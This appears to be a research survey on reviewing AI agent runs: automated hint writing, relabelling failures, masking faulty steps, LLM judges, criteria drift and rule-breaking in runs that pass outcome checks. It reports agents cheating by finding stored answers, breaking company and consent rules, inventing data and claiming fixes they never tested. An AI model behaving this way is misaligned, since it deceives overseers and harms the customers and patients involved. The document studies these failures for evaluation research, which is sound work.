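| No hints | 0.715 | 0.661 |
| Hints from one run, read in full | 0.718 | 0.715 |
| Hints from two runs, with zooming | 0.739 | 0.770 |

The hint writer with zooming also had a second run to compare, so the last two rows of the table don't show how much zooming alone contributes. Zooming still seems to matter a lot on some tasks. In sorting a list of hardware, the same agent succeeded 10% of the time with hints written without zooming and 70% with hints written with it. The hints written with zooming gave the right sequence of clicks, from opening the filter panel to running the filter, while the others sent the agent to the wrong menus.

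JEF-Hinter can also learn from failures alone. AutoGuide, an earlier method, compares a successful run with a failed one, so it can't write hints for tasks where the agent always fails or always succeeds. With GPT-5-mini as the agent, AutoGuide produced hints for 28 of the 125 MiniWoB++ tasks, and JEF-Hinter for all 125. Nekoei and colleagues report gains even on tasks that the agent had failed every time, where a developer has no good run to copy and would otherwise have to ask a person.

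With GPT-5-mini as the agent, success on WorkArena-L1 was 0.61 without hints, 0.66 with human hints and 0.68 with model-written hints from JEF-Hinter. This is weak evidence that the model writes better hints, because people wrote notes for only 16 goals and concentrated on cases where automated hints had failed, while the model wrote about five hints for each of 33 tasks.

As with GPT-4o's hints, a person no longer has to find the mistake or write the correction, and the benchmark still supplies the result of each run. But people still supply some knowledge through the hint writer's prompt, which explains what makes a step decisive and gives examples of good hints. One example advises using the Application Navigator, a part of ServiceNow, to find modules rather than the global search bar. Nekoei and colleagues describe searching in the wrong place as a common failure on WorkArena-L1. For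 that mistake, at least, a person had put most of the answer in the prompt before the model read any runs.

### Changing the task to fit the run

Suppose an agent has to find a supplier below a certain price. It compares seven suppliers correctly, but the cheapest is slightly over the limit. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) treats this failed run as a successful attempt at a different task, such as "Compare these seven suppliers and tell me which is cheapest." Once the new request replaces the old one, the run becomes a good example to imitate.

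The idea comes from a 2017 method for training robots, Hindsight Experience Replay. A robot arm that misses its target has still shown how to reach the place where it ended up. For a robot, the new goal can be a set of coordinates. For a language agent, a model has to work out what the run achieved and write a request that a user might plausibly have made. AgentHER does this as follows:

1. A classifier sorts the failures and discards runs with serious faults, such as contradictory reasoning or invented tool results.
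2. A model lists what the run achieved, using only facts that appear in the tool results.
3. GPT-4o mini writes a new request that the run satisfies and rates its confidence from 0 to 1.
4. Qwen2.5-72B, a model from a different developer, rates whether the run really satisfies the new request. If both ratings reach a threshold, the pair goes into the training data. If not, GPT-4o mini can try again, up to three attempts in all.

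Three specialist annotators then checked samples of the accepted pairs from WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites. They found that 5.9% of the pairs were wrong with GPT-4o mini as the only judge, and 2.9% with both judges. Asking the same model twice only reduced the error rate to 4.4%, which supports using models with different training. But the samples are small, with about 10 bad pairs in 169 for the single judge and 4 in 137 for both.

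The rule that both judges must agree has an exception. If no attempt passes, the published algorithm can fall back on a request that GPT-4o mini has rated but Qwen has not, provided the rating is at least 80% of the threshold. At the threshold that worked best, 0.5, a rating of 0.4 is enough.

Relabelling 3,000 failed runs cost $2.98, took 26 minutes and produced 2,144 training pairs. At 10 minutes per run, a person would need 500 hours just to read them. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained only on successful runs solved 17.8% of 200 WebArena tasks kept out of training, and adding the relabelled failures raised this to 26.5%. Training on the same failures under their original requests gave only 13.9%, so the gain doesn't come simply from more data.

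AgentHER never corrects the mistake, so nobody has to find the faulty step or suggest a better one. This also limits what the agent can learn, because the relabelled run shows it how to compare suppliers but not what to do when they all cost too much. Judgments of success also become harder to check, because there is no stored answer for a request that a model has just made up. Apart from the annotators' samples, the training data therefore depends on the two models' opinions. People also supplied the list of failure types, the definition of a serious fault and the threshold.

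### Leaving the mistakes out of successful runs

A run that passes its outcome check can still contain bad steps, and training on the whole run makes those steps more likely too. In *ROSS*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026) use a model to find these steps so that training can skip them. They start with runs from an agent's reinforcement learning, which developers normally discard as training continues, and keep only those that passed.

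For software-engineering agents, a reviewing model goes through the run step by step and checks whether each tool call had the right format, did what the agent intended, had the files and settings it needed, and ran. It does not count a reasonable test that fails as a mistake. A second model call then locates the shortest piece of text that contains each error. If it can't do so reliably, the run stays out of the training data.

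Training then imitates everything the agent wrote except those pieces. With $z_t$ for the $t$-th token of a run, and $m_t$ equal to 1 for tokens to imitate and 0 for all others, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{\sum_{\text{runs}} \sum_t m_t \log \pi_\theta(z_t \mid z_{<t})}{\sum_{\text{runs}} \sum_t m_t}.$$

The excluded text still appears in $z_{<t}$, the part of the run before token $t$. Suppose an agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, reads the error and switches to the right tool. The model isn't trained to make the bad call, but it does learn how to recover from one.

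On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the agent solved 64.2% after reinforcement learning. Further training on whole successful runs brought this to 65.2%, and training with the faulty parts left out brought it to 68.4%, a gain of 21 problems over the starting point. ROSS also drops some runs entirely, so these figures don't separate the effect of dropping runs from that of leaving out faulty parts. An experiment with single answers in mathematics, coding and instruction-following does separate them, and most of the benefit came from leaving out the bad parts of answers. The average score was 58.4 before the extra training and 57.7 after training on all the correct answers. It was 58.5 when the reviewer removed the bad ones from that set, and 62.2 when the reviewer also excluded the bad parts of the rest.

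Correct answers still contain bad parts as the model improves. In the coding experiments, the reviewer excluded about 23% of the text in the correct answers it kept early in training and 28% later, mostly because of redundant exploration.

An omission is harder to handle because there is no text to exclude. If a paper's authors all work at different universities, code that doesn't remove duplicate institutions still gives the right answer. The reviewer might notice the missing step, but its instructions forbid excluding valid code nearby, so the agent would keep learning to write the code without that step.

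With ROSS, nobody has to look for faulty steps or write corrections, because the good behaviour is already in the run. People still had to provide the tests that decide whether a run passed. They also wrote detailed instructions on what counts as an error. Before the agent's reinforcement learning, they removed tasks whose files exposed the project's version history or other material the agent could use to cheat.

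### Judges that gather evidence

A judge that only reads must decide from the run and some instructions. You et al. write this as $\hat{y} = J(x, C)$, where $x$ is the work to grade, $C$ is the supplied context, such as a list of criteria, and $\hat{y}$ is the verdict. In the salary task from OfficeBench, such a judge could redo the arithmetic from the figures in the run and notice that 99,750 is wrong. It could not find out whether the email had reached Rena, because it would have only the tool's reply and the agent's claim that the task is finished.

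A judge with tools can look for evidence itself, using the result of each check to choose the next, much as the agent did when it carried out the task. It might open `salary.xlsx`, calculate the total with a few lines of code and search Rena's mailbox for the message. It can also look up facts it doesn't know, such as the current recommended dose of a drug.

The tools a judge uses depend on the work it grades. In the earlier version of the survey, You and colleagues describe CodeVisionary, which grades generated code by running it, applying unit tests, taking screenshots and browsing the web. HERMES translates steps of a mathematical argument into a formal language and gives them to a theorem prover. Some of these judges follow a fixed list of checks, while others decide as they go what to look at and when to stop.

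So far, tools have not consistently made judges better. You et al. compared published and reproduced scores on three benchmarks in which a judge chooses the better of two answers. On RM-Bench, TIR-Judge, which can run code, scored 83.7%, while the best of the three reasoning-only judges scored 73.9%. On JudgeBench, TIR-Judge scored 66.7%, slightly below the best reasoning-only judge at 67.7%, and VerifiAgent, which has a search engine, a Python interpreter and a theorem prover, scored 45.5%. But these benchmarks consist of fixed pairs of answers, with no mailbox to open or files to inspect, so they are a poor test of whether tools help a judge grade an agent's run, where the case for tools is strongest.

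Tools also give a judge more ways to go wrong. It can check the wrong claim, misread a result or follow instructions planted in a web page, and a judge with permission to send emails could change the mailbox it is supposed to inspect. Each check also takes time, which adds up when a judge grades runs during training. A judge with tools takes over deciding whether a run succeeded, but someone still has to define success, choose the tools, restrict what the judge may change and decide when it should pass a case to a person.

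### Two conditions for removing the human reviewer

Alakuijala and colleagues considered two ways to remove the human from their method. A larger or more capable model could look for patterns in the failures and write the hints, if the developer has access to one. Alternatively, the agent could correct itself using feedback from its environment, such as code errors, failed tool calls or automatic checks of the result, if the environment gives informative signals when something goes wrong. They designed their method for cases where a developer can't rely on having either a stronger model or informative feedback.

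Ibrahim and colleagues met the first condition, since GPT-4o was much stronger than the agents it wrote hints for. A company training the most capable model available has no stronger model to write the hints. JEF-Hinter suggests that hints may still help in that case, because GPT-5 improved with hints that GPT-5 had written. The hint writer works after the run has ended, so it has the outcome and can compare the run with another attempt, which the agent could not do while it was working.

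This kind of hindsight depends on the second condition, because something has to show how the run ended. All four training and hint-writing methods above started with runs that an environment or tests had already marked as successes or failures. When there are no stored answers, Alakuijala and colleagues suggest looking for runs that hit the length limit or produced code errors, and labelling the rest by hand. The run with the duplicated institution would pass both of these automatic checks, so a person or an LLM judge would have to catch the duplication.

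## The case for people who keep reading and for fixed checks

Someone has to decide that the duplicated institution is a mistake before anyone can catch it. A developer who has never seen such an answer probably has no rule about duplicates, so a judge that works from the developer's instructions has none either. On the third view, this is normal. People can't write down everything they want from an agent in advance, because they work much of it out while reading runs, and each new version of the agent gives them something new to react to. They therefore have to keep reading, although a small, regular amount can be enough. Those who hold this view also prefer fixed checks to a model's opinion, because a persuasive report from the agent can't change the result of a file comparison.

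### Working out the criteria by grading

The main evidence that people learn what they want by grading outputs comes from *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), a study of nine practitioners who build products with language models. GPT-3.5 had been prompted to pick out up to three well-known people, companies or other entities from each of 100 tweets, and not to extract hashtags. Participants had up to 40 minutes to build automatic checks for its outputs with a tool called EvalGen. GPT-4 suggests criteria, which the participant can edit, and then writes several versions of a check for each criterion, either as Python code or as a prompt for an LLM judge. Meanwhile, the participant marks outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the version of each check that best matches those marks.

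The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out their criteria by grading. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. At least five of the nine wanted to add a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output, and at least five reinterpreted an existing one. Two participants at first rejected any output with an entity that was not a proper noun, but later decided to accept outputs if most of the entities were proper nouns. Another said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it," after noticing that the model sometimes dropped the # from a hashtag and listed "Nike". This participant was no longer sure what the rule against hashtags should forbid.

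Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled with more time, because the criteria depended on what the model produced, and a new model would produce something else. Forty minutes is too short to tell. The outputs were also only a few lines long, and nobody has repeated the study with runs of 70 messages, where reviewers would have far more to reconsider.

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, tested for drift more directly by collecting criteria before and after people saw outputs. Five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, ten people who had used such services and five language models wrote criteria for three requests each, such as one for advice on losing weight. They then read three answers to each request and revised their lists. The experts often added a criterion because of an error or a gap. One dietitian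 ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling after an answer recommended them. The models also added criteria, but these described what the answers already contained rather than what was missing or wrong. In one case, a teacher wanted a hint to stop after the first step, while a model wanted it to continue through the next steps.

This supports keeping people involved, though the models dated from 2024 and had only brief instructions. But the models' answers also influenced people's criteria. After reading an answer that opened by saying a food was a poor choice, a dietitian added a criterion that answers should say this right away. Some apparent learning may be people getting used to a model's output. The participants who relaxed their rule from all proper nouns to most may have understood the task better or just lowered their standards. A reviewer who reads one agent's runs for months could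 come to accept its recurring faults in the same way.

It is less clear how much a person's standards change from one sitting to the next. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The two ratings agreed only moderately, with an intraclass correlation of 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement. The second ratings averaged 0.44 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10, but that rise could be chance, and the researchers gave much the same weight to originality, clarity and the other qualities both times. This looks more like noise in the scores than a change in standards. People also revise ratings after acting on an answer, which is a better reason. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, a small study from 2026, some of the eight participants changed their ratings after trying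 out a model's recommendation or running its code.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether a model could sharpen the criteria without human help by rewriting those on which five judges from three companies disagreed. On news summaries, the judges' agreement with one another rose from 0.58 to 0.65 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, but they came no closer to the experts' ratings. On medical conversations and general chat, even the agreement among judges didn't rise by the 0.05 that Han and Kim had set in advance as a meaningful effect. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) describes a related risk, that a model revising the criteria for its own family of models can write that family's standards into them.

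### A judge that fitted its tuning cases

Even when people know what they want, a judge that agrees with them on a few cases may not agree on others. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports on several months of running systems that automatically rewrite prompts to raise a score. One judge rated the code in software directories from 1 to 5. After tuning on 15 directories, it exactly matched human engineers' scores on 80% of them, but on the full set of 54 it did so on 51.9%.

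These percentages correspond to 12 of 15 and 28 of 54. If the judge kept its 12 matches, it matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. But the engineers had scored only the 15, and the reference scores for the other 39 came from another model, which Wahi's team had tuned until it was within 0.3 points of the engineers on average. Some of the drop may come from errors in those reference scores, so the experiment can't show how often the judge would have matched the engineers on new code. Wahi admits that this puts a model in exactly the role the paper argues against, and says the alternative was no benchmark.

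Wahi rewrote the judge's instructions over four rounds, tightening the definitions, limiting the scores for known defects and adding verification steps, but exact agreement never rose above its starting level of 46.3%. It reached 51.9% only when the judge had to write its reasons before its score. Wahi concludes that restricting what a judge can do works better than giving it more advice. That may be right, but the improvement over the starting level is only three directories in a single run.

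Wahi describes eleven failures and sorts them into four classes:

- The judge misjudges the work. It gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to a service that kept allocating memory and never released it. The human expert gave 1.
- The code around the judge distorts the score. A model replaced the judge's whole scoring guide with a placeholder, the scoring program couldn't read the judge's replies, and it recorded a 3 for everything. Since 3 was close to the typical human score, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the broken prompt.
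- The reference labels are wrong. A program that loaded human decisions marked a contract as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The optimizer then deleted the agent's correct tax rules to match the label.
- The agent or the optimizer games the score. Agents found stored answers in their working folders and scored 100% on 47 contract cases. Without access to files, they scored 68.1%.

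Ordinary code caused both the placeholder and the missing tax clauses by following its rules exactly, so neither was a failure of a model's judgement. It took a human audit to discover the placeholder, so someone needs to read the results of fixed rules too.

### Checks that a model can't overrule

Wahi's system still has a model review each proposed change to an agent's prompt, because no fixed rule can tell whether a new instruction will help on other cases. The model's approval is necessary but not sufficient. Let $S$ be the current prompt, $p$ a proposed change and $S \oplus p$ the changed prompt. $M(p)$ is 1 if the change passes the mechanical checks, $T(p)$ is 1 if the model approves it, and $R$ is the pass rate on the training cases. The system applies the change only if

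$$M(p) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad T(p) = 1,$$

and keeps it only if

$$R(S \oplus p) \ge R(S).$$

The mechanical checks limit the number of edits and examples in a change, reject text that tells the agent to read files or run commands, and confirm that the prompt still loads and specifies the same output format. Wahi recommends four further safeguards. The agent runs in an isolated workspace with no stored answers to find. The model that proposes a change can't apply it. Some test cases are hidden from every model that works on the prompt, and the system reads only the total score on them. The developer also plants a case that an agent could pass only by cheating, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. This idea came from a faulty test case that required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, and the agents that had found the stored answers passed it.

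Over about 50 rounds of changes, these safeguards logged 13 rejections or reversals. In six of them, the model had approved a change that then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. This is good evidence against relying on a model that only reads a proposed change, but weaker evidence for the full set of safeguards, because Wahi ran no comparison without them and the 13 include the placeholder that a person caught.

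For contract edits and other free-form work, an LLM judge decides whether each case passes. The last condition, $R(S \oplus p) \ge R(S)$, then applies a fixed rule to the model's judgments, so a judge with a consistent bias can still steer the changes. Wahi also has no fixed remedy for a judge that gets its priorities wrong. One judge failed an agent because it reported an illegal three-year term with automatic renewal rather than a stray semicolon.

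### Automation that starts from what people notice

The third view allows for a lot of automation. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals*, advise developers to write free-form notes on a sample of runs, group the notes by kind of failure, and use the groups to decide what to measure. In *How many examples do I need for an eval?* (2026), they suggest starting with 100 varied runs and personally annotating at least the first 30. They recommend checking with code wherever an objective rule can identify a failure, since an LLM judge needs 100 to 200 labelled examples for each kind of failure. For systems already in use, AI Evals FAQ's *How often should I re-run error analysis on my production system?* gives a typical interval of two to four weeks between full reviews, with 10 to 20 runs read each week in between. At 10 minutes per run, the weekly reading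 takes about two to three hours. These numbers are rules of thumb from practice, and nobody has tested them against other schedules.

Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLibra*, automate the step from notes to measures:

1. A person reads a run and writes a comment, such as "If you find that the button is disabled, don't click it again." This takes less than five minutes.
2. A model splits the comment into separate points and links each one to what the agent did.
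3. Another model groups similar points from many runs into metrics. Each metric has a definition and examples of good and bad behaviour.
4. An LLM judge rates runs as good, bad or not applicable on each metric.
5. A model compares these ratings with the people's comments. *Coverage* is the share of the people's points that the ratings match, and *redundancy* is the share of the ratings that no person mentioned.

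The system tries different numbers of metrics and picks a set, usually of six to ten, that has nearly the highest coverage with minimal redundancy. With comments on 80 runs per data set, or less than seven hours of human time, coverage ranged from 60% for simulated social conversations to 88% for web tasks. Coverage was less than five percentage points lower on comments the system had not used to build the metrics. People who checked samples of the judge's ratings accepted 92% of them. That probably overstates how often they would have given the same rating themselves, because they saw the judge's rating first.

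AutoLibra can also add metrics as an agent changes. Zhu and colleagues used it to improve an agent's prompt for a puzzle game in three stages, with people commenting on 18 new runs before each stage. The first two sets of comments produced five metrics each and the third only one. The agent's success rate rose by about 20%, although the system was optimizing for the metrics, not success. New comments remained useful after the first stage, which is consistent with the third view. But the single new metric in the last stage suggests that, for one agent in one game, the number of things worth measuring may be limited.

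In Annotrace, the labelling tool by Huang and colleagues, a model reads ten randomly chosen runs and proposes up to three questions to ask about each step, such as "Was this step correct?", with up to four possible answers each. A person edits the questions, the model answers them, and the person corrects the answers. Annotrace records who gave each answer and never overwrites a human decision with a model's suggestion. The model takes three to five seconds per run, so most of the human time goes into checking. Huang and colleagues haven't measured how well that checking works. The 91% agreement they report is between two models on 22 answers, with no human labels. A person who sees the model's answer first may accept it too easily, and questions based on ten runs will probably miss rare mistakes.

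### What supporters of the other two views reply

Supporters of the other two views can answer that this much reading is too little to find rare mistakes, and that reading much more would cost too much. If a mistake occurs in one run in 500, someone who reads 20 random runs a week will wait 25 weeks on average to see it. A judge or a mistake filter can go through every run. Shankar and colleagues concede that only labelling every output could fully align a judge with its user, which would defeat the purpose of having a judge. Criteria drift even gives people a reason to use judges. When a developer changes a criterion halfway through, every earlier grade may be out of date, and a model can regrade a thousand runs far more cheaply than a person can. This assumes that the judge responds to the new wording, but in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), reversing the meaning of a criterion for medical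 answers reversed the verdict in fewer than a third of cases.

Fixed checks can assess only some criteria. Han and Kim's procedure gave a model four checks to choose from, covering repeated phrases, cut-off endings, formatting faults and word overlap with a source. The model matched none of the 75 criteria to any of them. With a larger set, it might have matched some, but no simple program can tell whether a summary of Rena's pay changes is clear.

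A fixed check can also apply the wrong rule very reliably. In the EvalGen study, two participants got the same piece of code for their rule about hashtags, which looked for the # character. It suited the one who wanted "Nike" without the symbol, but not the one who wanted the model to leave Nike out altogether. One of Wahi's checks compared the set of words $A$ that an agent quoted from a contract with the set $B$ that a human reviewer had marked, and required

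$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} \ge 0.5.$$

If the reviewer marked 60 different words and the agent quoted only the 25 that mattered, the result is 25/60, or about 0.42, so a correct answer fails.

Supporters of human-written hints can accept much of the case for continued reading, since *Memento No More* already has a person read new failures in every round. The two sides differ over the runs that pass the outcome check. Criteria drift starts when someone sees an output and realizes that something is wrong with it, and a person who reads only failures will never notice a problem in a run that passed.

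## Does failing the outcome check pick out the runs that need review?

How much people miss by reading only failed runs depends on how accurately the outcome check sorts runs. If the check fails a good run, a reviewer might spend ten minutes looking for a mistake that isn't there, but can see that the run was good. Nobody catches the mistake in a run that wrongly passes, because nobody reads that run. If the developer then trains the agent on its passing runs, the agent learns to repeat the mistake.

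### Good runs marked as failures

*AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested outcome checks for agents that work in a web browser. Experts read 1,302 runs from five benchmarks and judged whether each run had achieved its goal. The tasks included shopping, posting on a forum and updating business software. The benchmarks' own checks, which apply fixed rules written for each task, failed 44% of the runs that the experts considered successful (a recall of 55.9%). The experts agreed with 83.8% of the passes (the precision).

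In one task, an agent had to find the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. It replied in a full sentence that named Portland and then Acadia National Park, but it failed because the check accepted only the exact words "Acadia National Park".

Reviewers can spend a lot of time on successful runs that the outcome check failed. On WebArena, the experts judged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had succeeded in 55.1% of its runs, while the outcome check passed 30.8%. Even if all those passes were correct, at least 35% of the runs the check failed were successful. Someone who read 100 of the failed runs at ten minutes each would spend about six of the 17 hours on runs with nothing to correct. If a check's precision and recall stay the same, this share grows as the agent improves. With the overall precision and recall above, successful runs make up about 17% of the runs the check fails when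 the agent succeeds 30% of the time, and 33% when it succeeds half the time.

Lù and colleagues also tested twelve LLM judges on the same runs. The most precise, based on GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%. It recognised far more of the good runs than the fixed rules did, but also passed more of the bad ones. These scores are now mainly of historical interest because much stronger models have replaced the ones tested.

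A more recent audit found less waste. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.5 on 165 web tasks under four settings, for a total of 660 runs. The outcome check failed 468 of them, but human reviewers found that 47 of those, or 10%, had completed the task. Some gave the right answer in the wrong format. Others changed the website correctly in a way the check didn't register, or got a valid result and then ended with an action the check couldn't accept. The reviewers overturned a verdict only when they had clear evidence of success and could name the limitation in the check, so 10% is probably a low estimate. At ten minutes per run, reviewing those 47 runs would take about eight of the 78 hours needed to review all the failures.

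That time is still partly useful, because a person who notices that a check demands an exact phrase can loosen it, which corrects the verdict on every similar run. A language model that writes a hint for every failed run may do more harm, because it could invent a mistake in a run that actually succeeded.

A run can also fail without containing a mistake that a reader can find. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, a 2026 study of how to find the step that caused a failure, two people read the same 30 failed runs. One found no mistake in 11 of them, and the other found none in 7. The runs came from tasks that the agent sometimes solved, so a reasonable choice may have turned out badly. The readers may also have missed mistakes, since they gave exactly the same answer on only 15 of the 30 runs.

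### Careless or wasteful work in passing runs

In the web study, experts judged that one in six of the runs that passed the outcome check had not succeeded. A run can also reach the right result by a poor route, but how often this happens depends heavily on what counts as a fault.

Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTLENS*, looked for poor working methods in 1,136 passing runs by coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. Their software works without a language model:

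1. It labels each step as exploring the code, editing it, checking the result or bookkeeping.
2. It merges several passing runs of the same task into a graph of routes that are known to work. The run it is about to score is never part of the graph.
3. It scores the run from 0 to 100 on how well it covers those routes and how directly it moves from exploring to editing to checking.

A passing run that scores below 47 is a "Lucky Pass". These made up 10.7% of passing runs (122 runs), with rates by model ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1.

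In 42 of the 122 runs, the agent kept trying things until one worked. In 41, it made a partial fix that still passed the tests. In 19, it made a quick edit and never tested it, and in five it explored for far too long. The other 15 took an unusual but valid route, so they are not really faulty. Leaving out those 15 lowers the rate to 9.4%.

Some of these faults matter much more than others. A developer would want to know about a partial fix, because it is a wrong result that passed the tests. Excessive exploration mostly wastes money. In one run, GPT-4.1 had a working one-line fix that passed its tests at step 43, then looked through the same directories for another 57 steps. The run used 2.6 million tokens in total. A developer can find such waste by counting steps and tokens, without reading the run.

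People checked the labels on individual steps, with very high agreement, but not the verdicts on whole runs, so the 10.7% doesn't measure the share of runs that a human reviewer would reject either. The cut-off is the score that best separated passing from failing runs in a pilot, so a Lucky Pass is a passing run whose score is more like a failing run's.

Still, some of these runs clearly need review. Sixteen of the 122 come from a single task, repairing the Python library Requests. In two of the passing runs that Sahoo and colleagues describe for this task, the agent never edited the library's source code, and in one of those it only wrote a script to reproduce the bug. Either the unrepaired program passes the tests or the log is missing an edit. It would be worth knowing which before training on those runs, but a review of only failed runs would miss the problem.

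### Broken rules in passing runs

Agents that deal with customers have to follow procedures as well as get results. Two widely used benchmarks for such agents, τ-bench and its successor τ²-bench, put an agent in a conversation with a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or, in τ²-bench, a phone company. Their outcome checks mainly test whether the company's database ends up in the right state, which an agent can achieve while breaking the company's rules.

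*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) calls this *corrupt success*. It uses GPT-5 to examine runs by three agents on τ-bench for six kinds of fault, including breaking a policy, misstating it, inventing data and claiming actions the agent hadn't taken. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, which uses a language model to extract rules from the agent's prompt and check runs against them. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) uses scripts to check phone-company runs against rules from the company's policy. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) uses simulations built from 47 real cases in which an advocate helped a patient get care, and a program checks every action the agent takes.

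| | What counts as a fault | What checks for it | Passing runs with a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sahoo and colleagues | A low score for working method | Fixed rules | 122 of 1,136 (10.7%) |
| Vasudevan and colleagues | Acting without permission or evidence, or doing something prohibited | Fixed rules | 254 of 921 (28%) |
| Cao and colleagues | Any of six faults in actions or statements | GPT-5 | 27% to 78%, depending on the agent and domain |
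| Huang | Breaking any of 19 company rules | Fixed rules | 160 of 225 (71%) |
| Sharma and colleagues | Breaking any procedural rule found in the prompt or departing from the expected plan | GPT-5 mini | 48 of 58 (83%) |

The highest figure, 83%, is for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and includes some trivial faults. The model's most common violation was writing to the customer in the same message as a tool call, which the prompt forbids. It did this 449 times across 128 of its 140 runs, usually without affecting the result. Huang left a very similar rule out of the count because agents had broken it in 452 of 456 runs, and including it would have marked nearly every run as faulty.

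A strict enough set of process rules will flag almost every run. In *Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills* (2026), 162 of the 175 business-software runs with correct final numbers deviated from the expected process. In 55 of those 162, the agent used a tool that was not on an approved list, often a harmless utility. Dropping that rule didn't clear any runs, because all 55 had at least one other deviation.

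The phone-company runs contain a more serious example. Company policy forbids restoring a line after its contract has ended. In one run, the agent saw that a suspended line's contract had expired, but restored the line anyway after the customer paid an overdue bill, then transferred the customer to a human colleague. The run received full marks because the outcome check for that task only required the transfer and had no way to forbid an action. Agents broke this rule in 30 runs, and 22 of those passed.

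Runs that passed the outcome check broke the rules almost as often as runs that failed it. At least one of the 19 rules was broken in 71% of the 225 passing runs and 77% of the 231 failing runs. Many of the violations were small, such as not confirming that a reinserted SIM card worked, and four of the rules depended on information about the fault that the agent never received. Huang also looked for runs in which the agent acted or made claims without evidence, and found 117. In nearly all of them, the agent told the customer that the problem was solved without a test to show it. The outcome check had passed 71 of the 117.

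The patient-advocacy cases give better evidence about serious faults, and they involve much newer models. In 164 of the 254 passing runs with a fault, the agent lacked a permission it needed, usually the patient's consent. In 126, it acted or sent a message without the necessary evidence, and in 88 it did something the case prohibited. Some runs had more than one of these faults. Claude Opus 5 achieved every required result in 81.6% of its runs and Grok 4.6 in 66.0%, but both did so without breaking a rule in 52.5%. Choosing by outcome alone would therefore favour Claude Opus 5, even though its passing runs broke rules more often. However, the agents had only general guidance on advocacy, not the permission rules, so they had to work out when consent was necessary.

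Cao and colleagues did the most human checking. They read all 131 airline runs that GPT-5 had marked as corrupt successes and agreed with 94% to 95% of the labels, depending on the agent. The faults they confirmed included invented flight details and wrong refund totals. They did not report a similar check of the successes that GPT-5 had cleared, so the true rate of corrupt successes could be higher. Their method also counts every violation equally, whether the agent gave someone the wrong refund or worded a policy inaccurately.

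These benchmarks at least check more than the agent's own account of its work. A check based only on the agent's last message will miss more problems. For customer-management tasks in *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), grading only the final reply overstated the success rate by 10.5 to 11 percentage points compared with also checking the agent's actions and their effects. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), researchers planted faults in correct runs. When a fault left the final reply unchanged, a judge that saw only the reply flagged the faulty run no more often than the original.

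### The defence of reading only failures

Supporters of failure-only review can accept all of these figures, because the review is meant to find mistakes worth correcting and can do that without finding every faulty run. A mistake that matters will probably make some runs fail. For example, the agent that forgot to remove duplicate institutions failed when two authors shared an employer. Once a person has seen one such failure, a mistake filter can check passing runs for the same mistake.

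The coding runs support this argument. Agents repeated a failed action without changing anything in 46.0% of passing runs and 44.9% of failing ones. They undid progress and started over in 38.7% of passing runs and 39.5% of failing ones. Someone who reads only failures will therefore see these habits about as often as someone who reads only passing runs. Gan and colleagues also found plenty to work on in the 102 genuine failures from GPT-5.5's best setting, where agents scrolled back and forth, answered too early and left forms unfinished.

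By contrast, reviewers may find few faults in passing runs. The two people who read failed runs for *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* also read ten passing runs. One flagged none and the other flagged one. Ten runs are too few to estimate the fault rate well, since even if 26% of all passing runs were faulty, a reader would have a 5% chance of seeing no faults in ten.

People also don't need to look for violations of a rule that is already written down. A script can check every run for a forbidden restoration, and Huang showed that it could also stop one. A program that replayed the recorded runs and applied the contract rule before each restoration rejected all 30 forbidden calls. The remaining reason to read passing runs is to find faults that nobody has thought to write a rule for. Even then, reporting more faults is not always better. Sharma and colleagues warn that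 developers will stop paying attention if a tool reports every stylistic slip alongside security problems. They also ask whether an agent that does a simple sum correctly without the required calculator has done anything wrong.

The defence is weaker for faults that have little effect on the outcome. The forbidden restorations appeared in 22 of the 225 passing runs and 8 of the 231 failing runs. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, a person would need to read about 30 randomly chosen passing runs or about 85 failing runs. A person reading a failing run would also be looking for the cause of the failure, which may be unrelated to the restoration.

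Software that learns from the outcome check misses the same violation. Huang trained a simple model to raise an alarm during runs that were likely to fail the check. It caught 161 of the 231 failures but none of the 30 restorations. The same kind of model caught 22 of the 30 when its training labels marked restorations instead.

How much this matters depends on what the developer does with the passing runs. *Memento No More* trains the agent on corrected actions, so training mostly leaves a fault in a passing run unchanged. Reinforcement learning makes every action in a high-scoring run more likely, including the restoration. Training the agent to imitate passing runs causes the same problem. In both cases, the agent learns most directly from runs that nobody has reviewed.

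### How many passing runs to read

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 runs and 700 pass. If faults are as common as in the coding study, about 75 of the passing runs are faulty, and reviewers who read only the failures will miss them. At ten minutes per run, reading the 300 failures would take 50 hours, and reading all 700 passing runs would take another 117.

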